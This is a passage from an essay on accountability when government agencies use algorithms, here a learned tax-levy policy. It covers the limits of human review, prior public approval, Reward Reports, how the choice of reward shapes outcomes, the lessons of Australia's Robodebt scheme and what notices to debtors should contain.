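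These results are evidence against the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but they do not show that an agency should assume people can. The Colorado teams often had 15 minutes to discuss a report, while the tax officer had two minutes alone. The fourth premise holds even if review works well. If officers caught 80 percent of wrong levies, the agency head could still blame them for the other 20 percent.

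### Justifying the system first

Green proposes *institutional oversight* rather than dropping human review and letting algorithms act alone. Before using a high-stakes algorithm, an agency would have to show in a written report that the use is acceptable at all, that the algorithm is accurate and open to inspection, and that experiments support any planned human review. Developers would run these experiments first with members of the public, then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then review the report and decide whether the agency may go ahead.

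Cambridge, Massachusetts, has used a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. A city department publishes a report on the proposed technology, and the council discusses it at an open meeting and then votes.

Under this procedure, the agency head could not have relied on a promise that officers would check every levy. Legislators would have asked for the catch rate at two minutes per case. Officers would still answer for carelessness, but Green would reduce their blame if they could not reasonably have done the checking. Planted cases make that judgement easier because they measure how often officers working at the same pace open such letters. This officer was careless if the others open nine in ten, but did what almost anyone would have done under that target if they open one in ten.

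Requiring approval before a system is used delays its benefits. New York's tax department credited its learned policy with $40–50 million of extra revenue in a year, so a six-month review would have delayed $20–25 million. Greece's border-testing system operated for less than three months, so a review of that length would have taken up the whole season. Existing practice can also do harm, and nobody has to justify continuing it.

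The best evidence may also be available only after an agency starts using a system. No laboratory experiment could have measured the effect on hospital admissions that the Colorado trial found. An elected body could approve a limited trial first and decide on wider use after seeing the results.

Retraining also complicates prior approval, because requiring a vote on every quarterly update would leave the agency with an outdated policy. Approval could instead cover the reward, the permitted actions and the minimum review time, so the agency would need a new vote only to change one of these. With these limits, prior approval seems worthwhile for levies but not for reminder letters. Its value still depends on who takes part. People in debt to the tax office are unlikely to attend a council meeting, and Green accepts that involving the public properly remains an open problem.

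*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that the US states of Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building rules that include inventories, impact assessments and human review. Spatola, a social psychologist, warns that under such rules a person's presence can be mistaken for that person's judgement. In his research, people who got direct answers from an AI system came to rely on it more, and later missed even obvious errors. He wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after long use, because a test before launch cannot show this.

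### A mistake that is not in any file

Even an officer with unlimited time could not correct a badly chosen reward. Suppose that for one type of debtor a levy brings in an average of $470 after costs, and a payment plan brings in $400. If the agency's reward counts only this money, the policy will always recommend the levy for these debtors. If officials counted the hardship caused by a levy as a $100 cost, the levy would be worth $370 and the policy would recommend the plan. If they counted it as $50, the policy would still recommend the levy. Officials cannot tell from collection records which figure is right, because that depends on how much weight the state should give a debtor's hardship relative to its own revenue.

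An officer who thinks hardship should count for more would have to override every levy of this type, while a colleague approved them all. Debtors' treatment would then depend on who opened the file. Retraining would not help either, because the new data would show that each override cost the office $70, and the policy would keep recommending levies.

The discount factor, γ, involves a similar choice. With monthly steps, a dollar that arrives in a year counts as 28 cents if γ is 0.9 and as 89 cents if γ is 0.99. The lower γ favours emptying an account now over collecting instalments. An engineer might choose it to make training easier, without anyone at the agency noticing that it changes how the office treats debtors.

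Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, call the design of a reward "a political decision". A simulation in *Do You Trust the Process?* (Balepur, Pei and Sundaram, 2025) illustrates why. It models an organization that uses a learned policy to distribute a resource such as solar panels to a community whose members refuse its services if they stop trusting it. The more weight the reward gave to saving resources, the better the policy did by the organization's measure, and the more trust the organization lost. A quota for the number of people served improved fairness and trust in some cases but made the organization less successful. Because the researchers chose the formula for trust, the simulation shows that success and trust can conflict, but not how large the conflict would be in a real town.

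A *Reward Report* is a document that records what a system maximizes and why, and that its designers keep up to date. It has six sections, which the tax office might fill in like this:

| Section | Possible entry for the levy policy |
|---|---|
| System details | The office and vendor responsible; the dates when this reward applies; a contact |
| Optimization intent | Dollars collected minus staff costs; evictions are monitored but not part of the reward, with the reason |
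| Institutional interface | Effects on debtors and landlords; how a debtor can contest a levy |
| Implementation | How the office measures money and costs; the policy does not use letters; retraining is quarterly |
| Evaluation | Results on old records and in a pilot; the catch rate at two minutes per case |
| System maintenance | A review every six months, or sooner if upheld complaints pass a set limit; a log of changes |

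The log of changes distinguishes a Reward Report from most other AI documentation. An entry might read: "3 March: added a $100 cost for hardship after 41 upheld complaints. Approved by the deputy commissioner." An investigator could then see who changed the reward, when and why. The report can also name a group, such as a debt-advice charity, with the power to demand an audit.

A Reward Report could help most where an agency buys its system. Gilbert and colleagues imagine a vendor's policy that recommends when businesses should close during an epidemic. The officials do not know what technical choices the vendor made, and the vendor lacks the expertise to judge when the advice is suitable. Writing the report would force the officials and the vendor to compare what they know.

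But a report cannot force anyone to change a bad reward, so it must be backed by something like Green's public approval. The format is also unproven in public agencies. The worked examples in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* cover a chatbot, a game-playing program, film recommendations and traffic control. The format does not require reinforcement learning, though. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) recommends the same approach for other systems that collect data and pursue a goal set by their designers.

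### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when staff checks disappear and the rule is wrong. It used fixed rules, not a learned policy, to find welfare recipients who had supposedly been overpaid. In a case study, Clarke describes its aims as saving labour costs and recovering more overpayments, which are close to the reward in the levy case.

Australia's robodebt scheme relied on *income averaging*. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then has no income for six months and claims benefits. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights of the year, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight when she earned nothing, and the agency demands repayment. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission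 finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people during the scheme's online phase (reported in AIhub, *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt*, 2023). The Commission called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in IDM, *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*).

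Restoring the checks would have helped some people. An officer could have asked the student for payslips and seen that she had earned nothing while on benefits. But an officer told to accept averages would still have issued the same debt, only more slowly.

Neither tribunal decisions in individual cases nor public criticism forced the government to suspend Robodebt's income-averaging rule. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous decisions while the scheme carried on. Public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, but the scheme lasted almost three more years.

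No officer had approved the debts individually, so no junior official was obviously to blame, and the commission examined the people in charge. It rejected as "untrue" former prime minister Scott Morrison's evidence that he had been told averaging was established practice. The Goulburn Post reports that the commission also recommended referring several people, whom it did not name publicly, for criminal or civil action.

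Establishing this took a large inquiry, years after the scheme began. The commission heard 115 witnesses, and the government handed over more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). If officials had kept an honest, dated record of who chose averaging and on what legal advice, it could have answered some of the same questions much sooner.

The commission made 57 recommendations, including a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted 56, at least in principle, but promised only to consider the framework and the audit body.

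Staff who know that a rule is wrong also need a safe way to report it. In July 2026, a staff member at Services Australia, which pays benefits, alleged that the agency had threatened her over her part in the inquiry (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*). The allegation is unproven, but fear of such treatment could keep a tax officer from complaining about a two-minute target.

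### What the debtor needs

UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* points out that Robodebt's letters did not explain the basis of the debts, so people could not tell whether the debts were wrong. Recipients also had to find documents about their income from years earlier. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the royal commission wanted agencies to give people a clear path to review and a plain-language explanation, and to let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms.

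In the levy case, the woman needed to hear from the office before it took the money. A notice sent two weeks ahead might read:

"On 20 June we plan to take $1,800 from your bank account. Our system recommended this because you did not answer two calls and have money in the account. An officer approved it after looking at your call record and bank details. If you are ill or have lost income, contact us by 18 June. We will stop the levy while a different officer reviews your case."

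The notice gives her facts she can dispute, and she can see that the officer did not look at her hospital letter. The office should also send an earlier notice when it files the warrant that makes the levy possible.

A taxpayer should be told when an officer overrides the policy's recommendation. If the policy had recommended a payment plan and the officer chose a levy, the taxpayer would have a strong reason to ask why. Officers who expect to be questioned may hesitate to override even when they are right, so the notice should include the officer's reason for the override. It should also name the official responsible for the policy, because if it named only the officer, every complaint would go to the person with the least power to change the system.

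A right to complain leaves the work of challenging a wrong levy to the person affected, who may be in hospital. The agency can take over part of that work by treating each successful complaint as a possible sign of similar errors. If it carries out 5,000 levies a year and 4 percent of the files contain an unread hospital letter, a successful complaint about one such letter should lead it to check all 200 files, including those of people who never complained. It should refund money it took wrongly and pay for resulting losses such as bank charges.

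A tribunal decision against the rule itself needs a stronger response. The agency could commit in advance to suspend any type of recommendation that a tribunal finds unlawful until the agency head publishes a reply and the office records the change in the Reward Report.
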